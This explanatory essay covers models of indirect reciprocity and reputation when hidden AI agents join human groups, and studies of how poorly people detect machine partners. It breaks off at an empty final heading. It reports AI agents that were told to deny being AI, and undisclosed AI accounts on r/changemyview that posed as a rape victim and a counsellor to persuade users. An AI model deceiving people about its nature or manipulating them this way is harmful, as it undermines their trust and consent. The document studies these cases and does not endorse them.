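# Cooperation and reputation when people cannot tell which partners are machines

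## How reputation keeps strangers cooperating

In indirect reciprocity, one person helps another, onlookers learn of it, and one of them later helps the helper. Biologists and economists study it because kinship, friendship and repeated dealings leave much human cooperation unexplained, such as when people go out of their way to help strangers they will never meet again. It works only if people can find out how others have behaved, so it matters who or what those others are. A growing number of them are social bots, chatbots and AI agents, some not marked as machines.

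*Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (van Apeldoorn and Schram, 2016) tested whether people are more likely to help strangers who have helped others. In an online community of 5.5 million members, van Apeldoorn and Schram sent 189 requests for a free service from travellers whose profiles were alike, except that half showed a history of providing the service to others. Members had only the profile to go on. Saying yes took some effort and brought no payment, and the member and the traveller would probably never deal with each other again. Members agreed straight away to 28.1% of the requests from travellers with a history of helping and to 12.9% of the rest. The samples are small, and of the four kinds of traveller (Dutch and Israeli, men and women), the Israeli women did not benefit from such a history. The experiment also doesn't establish whether members were rewarding past kindness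 or simply trusted a known helper more.

### The donation game

The donation game reduces this exchange to two numbers. Players meet in random pairs, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or can refuse, in which case neither player gains or loses anything. If b = 2 and c = 1, a donor who helps loses one point and the recipient gains two. The donor therefore does one point better by refusing, whoever the recipient is and whatever the recipient has done. But if every donor reasons this way, everyone stays at zero, whereas if all donors helped, a player who served once in each role would end up one point ahead.

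Two people who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity, since each knows that the other could refuse to help next time. Strangers who are refused help never get the chance to refuse in return. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that reputation can take the place of repeated meetings. Each player in their simulation has an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each strategy sets a threshold k and helps anyone whose score is at least k. With 100 players and 125 random pairings per generation, a player had about 2.5 interactions in a lifetime, so the same two players rarely met twice. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was the threshold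 of zero, which helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. The benefit of help in that run was ten times its cost, a ratio that strongly favors cooperation.

Most later models replace the running score with two labels, good and bad, and compare three strategies. Some players always help, defectors never help, and discriminators help only partners labeled good.

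### How much people must know about each other

Suppose that everyone discriminates, everyone starts out good, and only a player's latest act as donor counts. One player considers refusing a good partner. The refusal saves c on the spot and leaves a bad label, which lasts until the player's next turn as donor. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so between two turns as donor a player is a recipient once on average (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on). In that turn the partner knows the label with probability q and, knowing it, refuses. A partner who knows nothing gives the benefit of the doubt. The refusal therefore costs q × b in expected help, and it is a bad bargain when qb is larger than c, which is to say when

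q > c/b.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper (c = 1) and gives the recipient 2 (b = 2), reputation can sustain cooperation among selfish players only if the probability q that a partner knows a player's reputation exceeds one half. When q is 40%, a player who refuses to help saves 1 point but loses an average of 0.8 in help from later partners, so selfish players refuse. When q is 75%, refusing still saves 1 point but loses an average of 1.5, so selfish players help.

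This assumes that the game lasts long enough. If it may stop after any round, some refusers go unpunished because they never become recipients afterwards. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that the average number of rounds must then exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the example, this means more than 3 rounds when everyone's reputation is known, more than 5 when q is 0.75 and more than 11 when q is 0.6. When q is 0.5, no number of rounds is enough.

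The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favours helping a relative when the degree of kinship exceeds c/b. Here the degree of acquaintance replaces the degree of kinship, and acquaintance falls as groups grow. When Nowak and Sigmund let only about ten onlookers see each act, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

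People playing for real money respond to reputation. In an experiment described in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Wedekind and Milinski let Swiss students pay 2 francs to give another student 4. The students played under pseudonyms and could see each recipient's earlier choices. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), a review of this research, reports that recipients with better reputation scores were more likely to get money, and that donors gave far more often when they knew others would hear of it.

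Even where q is high enough, cooperation needs enough discriminators. If they are only a share x of the population, a player with a bad label loses only their help, and the same reasoning gives the condition bqx > c for a long game. With b = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.75, more than two thirds of the players must discriminate. Their share can fall below that because, once the defectors have gone, discriminators and players who always help earn the same, so their proportions drift at random. When the always-helpers become too numerous, defectors return and exploit them until discriminators drive the defectors out again. Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations kept repeating this cycle.

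### Who counts as good

So far a refusal has always earned a bad label, but that is only one of several social norms, or assessment rules. Observers use a norm to assign a donor a reputation based on what the donor did and, under many norms, to whom. Modellers usually compare four norms, which Pires and Santos (2024) set out as follows in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*. The entries give the donor's new label.

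| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad partner | bad | good | bad | good |

All four norms have the same rules for good partners and differ only in the last two rows. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) gave the fourth its name and found that selection and mutation in its model led to this norm, under which helping a free-rider is an offence.

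Image scoring labels people by whether they helped or refused in their last interaction. Suppose Ben never helps anyone, and Ana, a discriminator who helps only people with good labels, refuses him. Ana now has a bad label. Carla, also a discriminator, knows only that Ana's last act was a refusal, so she refuses Ana and gets a bad label too. Two cooperative people have lost their good standing because of one free-rider, and the refusals continue until they reach a donor who has not heard about the last one or who helps everyone.

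With q at 0.75, Ana saves 1 by refusing Ben and loses 1.5 afterwards, the same trade-off that made it worthwhile to help a good partner. Under image scoring she therefore does better to help Ben too, and if everyone does the same, Ben loses nothing by refusing to help others. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) makes the general point that a partner's image has no effect on the donor's own future, so a donor has no strict reason to help some partners and refuse others. The paper shows that in the donation game, records of only each player's own acts cannot support cooperation that every player strictly prefers to continue.

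*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with this. Its agents learn from their own rewards, and discrimination was stable under image scoring whenever γq > c/b, where γ is a number below one that measures how much an agent values future rewards. (With γ at 0.9, the example needs q above 0.56.) But the agents always refused bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. The difficulty that Clark and colleagues identify lies in choosing how to treat bad partners.

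Under simple standing and stern judging, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good label. Ohtsuki and Iwasa, as Nowak and Sigmund recount in their 2005 review, analyzed all 4,096 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule, including rules that consider the donor's own standing. Only eight kept cooperation going and resisted every rival strategy, and all eight excuse such a donor. Image scoring and shunning do not, although shunning, which Nowak and Sigmund thought "grossly unfair", won one computer tournament with short games and errors of perception.

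Judging people this way takes a lot of information. To judge Ana, an observer must know Ben's standing, which depends on the standing of the people Ben refused, and so on back. Whether people judge like this at all is less certain than the models suggest. In the first experiment of *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, 200 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing service rated four scenes, one for each row of the table, and judged the refusal in the last row to be neither justified nor unjustified. *Helping in humans and other animals* describes the evidence as mixed. Early experiments suggested that such rules were too complicated for people to use, while later ones found that the circumstances of an act do affect how others rate it. Players in some of the older experiments gave more readily just after making a justified refusal, as if they expected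 others to hold it against them.

### Copying whoever does better

Players in these models copy others who are doing well, rather than working out the sums above. In the model of Pires and Santos, a player compares their own strategy's average payoff with that of another player's strategy and switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Here Δ is how much more the other strategy earns, and β sets how strongly earnings count. With β = 1, a player adopts a strategy that earns one point more 73% of the time and one that earns one point less 27% of the time. Occasionally a player picks a new strategy at random. The model also includes three kinds of error, each with a chance of 1 in 100 in the main runs: a donor does the opposite of what they intended, an observer assigns the wrong label, or a donor misreads a label.

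A population like this never settles permanently on one mix of the three strategies, so the models calculate the share of time it spends at each mix in the long run and, from that, how often donors help. Pires and Santos call this rate of helping the cooperation index.

Cooperation can fare much worse in the long run than q > c/b suggests. In their model, everyone knows everyone's label apart from errors, so q is close to 1. But with b = 2 and c = 1, and before any machines join, a population of 100 spends most of its time with nearly everyone refusing to help, whether the norm is image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. The condition ensures that a population of discriminators can resist defectors, but not that a population will come to consist of discriminators.

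### One shared verdict or many private ones

Reputation can also be public or private, a distinction that *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) describes in terms of gossip. When reputation is public, everyone holds the same opinion of each person, usually because news travels fast. Ratings on the auction site eBay come close to this, since any member can look up any other's total. When reputation is private, each observer keeps a separate record based on what they happen to have seen, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation with ten onlookers per act.

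Whether reputations are public or private matters because private lists of who is good come to differ. Ana thinks Ben is a free-rider and refuses to help him. Carla has seen only Ben's one good deed, so she thinks Ana refused a good man and lowers her opinion of Ana. Both women applied stern judging correctly, but observers now disagree about Ana as well as Ben, and the next refusal can add a third person. According to Nowak and Sigmund, norms that excuse justified refusals survive errors of perception when reputations are public, but the same errors can undermine cooperation when people hold different views of one another.

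### Where a hidden machine fits in

Machines can play the donation game too. A machine is hidden if its partners do not know it is a machine and have no reliable way to find out. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) lets a machine take any of three roles, though the people in its model know what it is. As a donor, the machine rewards some people and refuses others. As a recipient, it gives people a chance to earn or lose a good reputation. Someone who refuses a machine that passes for a person in good standing gets the same bad label as someone who refuses an actual person in good standing. As an observer, it judges others and acts on its judgements, and it can pass them on where judgements spread through gossip.

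In all three roles, the machine keeps following the strategy its designer chose, however badly it does, while people in the models copy whoever does better, which may include the machine. The machine's owner can also run the same strategy on any number of accounts, and each account that passes for a person counts towards, or against, the share of discriminators that cooperation needs. Pires and Santos assume that such copies share a single set of verdicts, so the copies never disagree, and when one stores a reputation wrongly, they all do.

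A fixed strategy is a simplification for agents built on language models, because their designers do not fully control how they behave. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve such agents play a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Each generation lasted 12 rounds, and new agents saw the strategies of the most successful half of the previous generation. After ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned significantly more than groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups on GPT-4o. These models are long out of date. Results also varied between runs with the same model, so even a developer who picks the model and writes the instructions may not know which strategy the agents will adopt.

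People may not give a machine the credit they would give a person for the same behaviour. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that a machine can follow a cooperative strategy and still be seen as less entitled to help in return. This difference disappears when people don't know that a partner is a machine, because they judge, repay and copy it as they would a person.

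## Whether people can tell: hidden AI teammates and hidden AI commenters

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell which partners are machines by putting undisclosed AI agents into groups of three. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to do one of three tasks: rank salvaged items by their usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen forest, decide whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger or ten pedestrians, or invent a film plot. Groups had zero, one or two agents, and everyone appeared under a neutral name such as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

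The researchers gave the agents written instructions but no special training for the task. The agents were to write short, casual messages with the odd spelling mistake, and to laugh off any question about whether they were AIs. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and wrote a message half the time. The researchers made some agents supportive and others contrarian.

Afterwards, 786 participants gave 1,572 verdicts on whether their teammates were "human" or "AI", with "not sure" as a third option. They labeled AI teammates as AI 31.7% of the time and human teammates as AI 27.6% of the time. They labeled AI teammates as human just over half the time.

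### How well people told them apart

A judge who calls everyone a machine will catch every machine, so the 31.7% means little without the 27.6%. The statistic d′ ("d-prime") combines the two. In the model behind it, each teammate seems more or less machine-like to a judge, who says "AI" when that impression passes some threshold. Impressions of human teammates form one bell curve and impressions of AI teammates form another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations.

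In a bell curve, 31.7% of cases lie more than about 0.48 standard deviations above the peak, and 27.6% lie more than about 0.59 above it. The judges' threshold was therefore about 0.48 above the machines' peak and 0.59 above the people's, so the peaks were roughly a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Without the rounding, this distance, called d′, was 0.117. If half of all teammates were machines and a judge set the threshold midway between the peaks, 84% of verdicts would be correct with a d′ of 2, 69% with a d′ of 1, and 52% with a d′ of 0.117. The margin of error for d′ includes zero, which would mean pure guessing. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

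Yet the conversations contained many clues. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the messages, such as vocabulary and tone, and tested it on groups it had not seen. In groups of two people and one agent, it identified the agent 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen agent got a higher machine score than a randomly chosen person 98.3% of the time. The classifier did just as well without timing information. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") than people, and their vocabulary was more varied.

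Participants who thought a teammate was an AI tended to mention speed, fluency and repetition, or said that the teammate seemed to follow a script. These suspicions were barely related to whether the teammate was actually an AI. People were less likely to suspect teammates who wrote in a conversational style or replied slowly, although a conversational style was a strong sign of an AI agent, and slow replies were also a sign of one across the whole sample.

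The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled conversations with the same agents. An agent with other instructions might leave different traces, and people who meet strangers online have no labelled examples to learn from.

### When judges know that a machine is present

Participants in that experiment had no reason to suspect a machine, which may have made them worse at spotting one. But judges who know a machine is present can also fail. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people in Finland question two respondents in Finnish, knowing that one was a person and the other a language model, ChatGPT 5.2. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had expected the model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up little of its training data. Judges who went by language were wrong more often than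 right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that a respondent was human. Asking about memories and tastes worked a little better. With only 36 judges, the study could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

A larger experiment suggests that people can tell machine-written answers from human ones, but less well with a newer model. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) showed 3,824 people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked them to pick out either the person's or the machine's. With GPT-4, sensitivity (d′) was 1.36 for people looking for the machine's answer and 1.10 for people looking for the person's. With GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A simple classifier using features such as punctuation and typing errors still told GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. People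 continued to use length as a cue, though it distinguished only GPT-4's answers from human ones, not GPT-5's. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where participants in short live group discussions generally identified the AI agents with fairly high accuracy, though some agents passed as human. These participants knew they were in a Turing test, but so did the Finnish judges, so the design of the agents probably matters too. Experience with chatbots does not reliably help. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, frequent users were better at identifying the machine's answer but no better at identifying the person's. In a test of 284 people described in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), neither chatbot use nor knowledge of language models consistently predicted accuracy.

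### What a verdict of "AI" is worth

If 200 of a site's 1,000 accounts are machines, and its users judge as well as the participants in the experiment with hidden teammates, they will label about 63 of the machines (31.7%) and about 221 of the people (27.6%) as AI. Only 22% of those 284 suspected accounts are machines, compared with 20% of all accounts. A verdict of "human" is no more useful, since it lowers the chance that an account is a machine only to 19%.

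Asking more people helps slowly. Each verdict of "AI" multiplies the odds that the account is a machine by 31.7/27.6, or about 1.15. The odds start at 1 to 4, so ten people would all have to say "AI" before the account was as likely as not to be a machine. This assumes that they judge independently. If they share the same mistaken ideas about how machines write, their agreement is weaker evidence.

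### Voice and video

These findings come from text, and Yan and colleagues warn that richer media may change the result. Speech does seem to give people more clues. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded short conversations between people and nine AI systems that talk, including GPT-4o, and had 397 listeners judge whether a speaker was human. Listeners judged the AI systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they rarely said "um". But these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the listeners overheard the conversations instead of taking part.

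Single clips are harder to judge. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online game judged whether a voice was real. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players recognised 61.3% of them. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), people watched silent five-second videos of a person speaking and recognised 52.6% of the AI-generated ones and 76.0% of the real ones.

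The same sum as before shows what a suspicion is worth in each medium.

| Experiment | Medium | Machines or fakes judged as such | People or real clips wrongly suspected | Chance that a suspicion is right, if 20% are machines or fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | text chat | 31.7% | 27.6% | 22% |
| Müller and Choong | voice clips | 71.2% | 35.9% | 33% |
| Shykula and colleagues | silent video clips | 52.6% | 24.0% | 35% |

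So a suspicion about a voice or a face is more likely to be right than one about a text, but it is still wrong about two times in three. Recognizing a cloned voice is also slightly different from recognizing a machine partner, because a person can speak through a cloned voice. None of these experiments tested people in a live voice or video call with a machine that hid what it was.

Practice with feedback helps somewhat, though people seldom learn whether their suspicions were right outside a laboratory. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged fake and real videos with sound, received feedback and judged them again. Their accuracy on one set rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, but their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

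### People under suspicion

In all three experiments in the table, people wrongly suspected at least 24% of the genuine cases. Such suspicion can lower trust in the person suspected, as Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) found in *AI-Mediated Communication*. They asked people to rate how far they would trust Airbnb hosts, based on the hosts' profiles. The average rating was 66.64 out of 100 both in the group that believed the hosts had written all the profiles and in the group that believed an AI system had. In two further experiments, participants believed that the set was mixed, and they trusted hosts less if the profile was labelled as AI-written or if they suspected that it was. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

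People had written every profile, so every host who lost trust lost it by mistake. Different participants also tended to suspect the same profiles, so the loss falls repeatedly on people whose writing others associate with machines, and ten accusers can all be making the same mistake. Such mistakes matter in settings like the field experiment by van Apeldoorn and Schram, where members deciding whether to help a stranger had only a profile to go on.

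Later research found the effect in chats, online dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), which examines who gets suspected of using AI. It is less clear whether disclosing AI use helps. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), on suspicion in book reviews, cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), by contrast, readers of research abstracts expressed more trust when told about AI assistance. When told nothing, they often suspected AI even in abstracts that people had written unaided.

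People can trust AI teammates without recognizing them as machines. In the experiment with hidden teammates, participants rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.47 for people and 4.87 for contrarian agents. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that contrarian agents made participants feel less safe speaking up in the group, whether or not the participants were good at detecting agents. Someone who mistakes such an agent for a person will blame or credit a person for what it does.

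### The experiment on r/changemyview

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by researchers from the University of Zurich, describes how they used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 posts in r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling anyone. On this forum, which is part of the discussion site Reddit and has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta".

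The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. The reply went up after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, and a researcher checked each one for harmful content.

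Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those in the community's style 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. These rates come from only 478 posts, because the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "comment karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so users gave machines the standing meant for good contributors. The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than the teammate experiment provides, because nobody asked the users, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves.

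The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that the researchers had manipulated members without asking anyone first. Reddit suspended the accounts and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

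Some of the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement were about trust. The research director of a Cornell University lab that studies online communities asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch wrote that this trust had always been misplaced. Another replied that they would stop letting strangers online change their mind if such comments became common.

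The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university later announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. The university also said it would review how it assesses such studies. The researchers' public link to the draft stopped working, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy.

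## Hidden machines in a model with shared reputations

The accounts on r/changemyview collected karma under the same rules as everyone else, because users took them for people. In 2024, Pires and Santos modelled what happens to human cooperation when machines join a population in which everyone has a reputation. The effect depends mainly on the machines' strategy. A few machines that help only those with good reputations can make a selfish population cooperative. Machines that always help barely change how people behave, and a few that never help destroy existing cooperation.

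### How the model works

The model has 100 players, some of them machines, who meet at random and play the donation game. Reputations are public, and each player always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation. The machines never change their strategy, but people can copy it.

Pires and Santos start with one mix of strategies, for example 30 players who always help, 50 who never help and 20 discriminators. They let the labels settle and calculate how often players using each strategy have a good label. To save computing time, they do this for 25 players and scale the result up. From the labels they calculate what each strategy earns on average, which is b times the chance of receiving help minus c times the chance of giving it. Then one person reconsiders, using the copying rule described earlier, with a random switch one time in a hundred. They repeat the calculation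 for all 5,151 possible mixes of 100 players. This gives the odds of moving from any mix to its neighbours, and from those odds the share of time the population spends at each mix in the long run.

In one version of the model, machines earn their labels under the same norm as people. In another, all machines are labelled good, or all are labelled bad, whatever they do. Pires and Santos added the fixed labels to represent blanket optimism or scepticism about technology. The first version can also be interpreted as describing hidden machines, which people judge as they would a person, and the second as describing recognised machines, which people may stereotype. Pires and Santos do not present the versions this way.

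An experiment with real people supports the first half of this reading better than the second. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, put 2,192 people into groups of four in which two members were bots. Each member could give up to ten tokens to a neighbour after seeing how much that neighbour had given to someone else, and tokens doubled in value when given. The bots gave as much as their neighbour had given. Participants who believed that all four members were people gave about as much to bots as to people. Those who knew which members were bots gave about half a token less on average, and the drop came from people whose neighbour was a bot.

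In a second experiment, 1,985 people decided whether to give a token to a partner whose last decision they knew. They gave to 43% of the bots that had helped and about 12% of those that had refused, compared with 68% of the people who had helped another person and 16% of those who had refused to help one. So people judge a recognised bot by its conduct, but they reward good conduct less in a bot than in a person. A label that never changes exaggerates this difference.

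### What a few discriminating machines do

In the main runs b is 2 and c is 1, a ratio at which people in the model hardly cooperate without machines. Pires and Santos found that cooperation of this kind needs a ratio of about 2.5. But when four of the 100 players were discriminating machines that earned their labels the same way people did, cooperation became considerably more common under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. The machines were only 4% of the players, so their own cooperation cannot account for the increase. Most of the new helpers were people who had become discriminators.

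A calculation with a simplified version of the model, which is not from the paper, shows how so few machines can have this effect. It leaves out errors, random switches and players who always help, and it sets β, the weight that people give to earnings, at 1. Under simple standing or stern judging, refusing to help a partner with a bad label earns a good label, so when nearly everyone defects, about half of the defectors have good labels at any time. A discriminator gives up points to help these defectors and gets little back, because few others help anyone. If a tenth of the players discriminate, a discriminator earns 0.42 points less per round than a defector, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient. When the two compare earnings, the defector copies the discriminator 40% of the time, and the discriminator copies the defector 60%.

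If all ten discriminators are people, they give up discriminating 152 times for every 100 times a defector takes it up, and the strategy dies out. If four of the ten are machines, only the six people can give it up, so the figure falls to 91 and discrimination spreads. Between about 13 and 42 discriminators, people again give it up more often than defectors take it up, but by no more than 12%, which a run of luck can overcome. Above 50, discriminators earn more than defectors, so discrimination can spread without the machines.

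People can copy the machines, but the machines also help people with good labels and refuse people with bad ones, which makes a good label more valuable. To separate the two effects, Pires and Santos reran the model without letting people copy machines. The machines then had less effect, but the results followed the same pattern. This version may be more realistic where people recognise a machine and would not copy it.

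Under image scoring, cooperation peaked with a small share of machines and then fell slightly as their number grew. Under shunning, machines with earned labels had little effect on cooperation. Shunning gives a bad label to anyone who refuses a bad partner, so discriminators surrounded by defectors get bad labels and start refusing each other.

Pires and Santos also tested other values of the benefit b. With b at only 1.1 times c, discriminating machines still brought cooperation close to its maximum under simple standing and stern judging, but they had to make up about 15% of the population instead of about 5%. (The paper prints these shares as 0.15% and 0.05%, which must be a slip, since 0.15% of 100 players is less than one machine.) With b at five times c, people cooperate moderately under those two norms even without machines, and discriminating machines raised cooperation further, much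 as before.

As a check, Pires and Santos included a norm that always labels everyone good, so that reputation carries no information. Under this norm, cooperation rose only in proportion to the number of machines, because discriminators helped everyone and people had no reason to copy them.

### Machines with a fixed name

Machines raise cooperation more if everyone always considers them good. Discriminating machines with this permanently good label were the only kind that sharply raised cooperation under all four norms, including shunning. Under shunning, a discriminator who has lost a good reputation can regain it by helping one of these machines, because they are always in good standing.

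At b = 2, a few machines with a permanently bad label still raised cooperation under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging, because people could copy their strategy. As their share grew, cooperation fell again, because the machines refuse one another over their bad labels and discriminating people refuse them too. At b = 5, adding them lowered cooperation under stern judging.

If hidden machines are those with earned labels, hiding them helps cooperation in this model when people would otherwise despise machines that discriminate fairly, and hinders it when people would otherwise admire them. Pires and Santos warn that the second result is not a reason to trust AI uncritically, because their model leaves out the risks of trusting it too much.

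With machines present, cooperation under simple standing and stern judging held up until players assigned or read labels wrongly quite often, and then dropped sharply. Under image scoring and shunning, even an error rate of one in a hundred noticeably affected cooperation.

### Machines that always help or never help

In the model, defectors exploit machines that help everyone. These machines help people with bad labels as readily as people with good ones, which removes part of the reason to keep a good label. When Pires and Santos left out the machines' own acts, people cooperated about as much as before. In a 2025 summary of the model, Pires goes further and says such machines encourage people to defect.

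Guo, Shen and colleagues found something similar in *Facilitating cooperation in human-agent hybrid populations through autonomous agents*, which models single encounters. Machines that always cooperated had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does. They helped in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates too.

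In Pires and Santos's runs, machines that never help reduced cooperation the most. A small share of them eliminated it under every norm, even when the benefit of help was high. The results at high benefits are more informative, because at a low benefit (b = 2) there was hardly any cooperation to lose.

### A simpler calculation of how many machines cooperation can bear

Extending the condition q > c/b from the first section gives a rough limit on the share of machines. This calculation is also not from the paper. It assumes that every person discriminates and tests whether one of them would do better by never helping.

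Let m be the share of machines, and let people give unknown partners the benefit of the doubt. With b = 2, c = 1 and q = 0.8, someone who never helps still gets help from the 20% of people who do not know their reputation. A good reputation therefore adds b × q = 1.6 points per round if all partners are people, and 1.6 × (1 − m) if only people reward it. Keeping a good reputation means giving up 1 point for each partner helped, so people do better by defecting once this loss exceeds the gain.

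| What the machines do | Gain from a good name | Cost of helping | Share of machines above which defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 1.6 × (1 − m) | 1 | 37.5% |
| Never help, and their record follows them | 1.6 × (1 − m) | 1 − 0.8 × m | 75% |
| Never help, and no record follows them | 1.6 × (1 − m) | 1 | 37.5% |
| Discriminate as people do | 1.6 | 1 | no limit |

The limit on the share of machines is 1 − c/(bq) whether they always help or never help, unless people can track the ones that refuse. Both kinds treat everyone alike, so only people reward a good reputation. If 40% of players are such machines, a good reputation brings in 0.96 points, less than the 1 point a player gives up to keep it.

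Tracking doubles the limit because, 80% of the time, discriminators recognise a machine that never helps and refuse to help it. This saves them the cost of helping without harming their reputation. The limit is then (bq − c)/(q(b − c)), or 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

If a machine that refuses to help keeps one account, people can track its refusals and treat it like any other free-rider without knowing it is a machine. If it can shed its record, for instance by opening a new account, people keep helping it and the limit falls to 37.5%. In this calculation, a hidden machine is dangerous only because it has no lasting record.

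The 75% limit also assumes that a record identifies a habitual refuser. If a label reflects only the latest act, as in Pires and Santos's model, simple standing is too lenient on refusers. A defector who refuses a bad machine gets a good label, as if the refusal had been a punishment, and so do machines that refuse each other. If a third of players are machines, a human defector would have a good label a quarter of the time. The gain from a good name and the cost of helping would then both be 0.8, so the limit falls to about 33%, slightly below the limit for machines that nobody can track.

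### Why the full model is harsher

Even 33% is far more than the small share of never-helping machines that ended cooperation in the full model. The results differ partly because the calculation tests whether a population of discriminators can resist one defector, while Pires and Santos study how people behave over a very long time, whatever strategies they start with.

Imitation reduces cooperation when the machines never help, just as it increased cooperation when they discriminated. Human defectors can switch strategies or disappear, but the machines never change and are always there to copy. Random switching produces new defectors even when defecting is not advantageous, and new always-helpers, whom defectors can exploit. In a population of only 100, a losing strategy can also spread widely by luck. Pires and Santos mention both the number of examples to copy and the changed payoffs as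 causes of the machines' influence, but it is harder to tell how much each contributes when the machines never help.

Errors are a small part of the explanation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derived the exact condition under which discriminators resist any rare rival strategy in a very large population with public reputations. For both simple standing and stern judging, it is

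b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)),

where μ is the chance that an observer assigns the wrong label, μₑ the chance that a donor who means to help fails to, and ε the chance that a refusal looks like help. These are not quite the errors that Pires and Santos model, but they are close. If each is 1%, b/c has to exceed only 1.04, so mistakes this rare can hardly explain why people in the full model need a ratio of about 2.5.

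How people change their behaviour matters more. The reward-learning agents of Geng and colleagues could sustain cooperation under each of the eight norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa singled out, as long as they almost always knew each other's reputations and γ, the weight on future rewards, exceeded c/b, which is 0.5 when b/c = 2. Imitators in the model of Pires and Santos mostly defect at that ratio. However, Geng and colleagues tested whether cooperation lasts once it exists, which is easier than getting it started.

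### What the model leaves out

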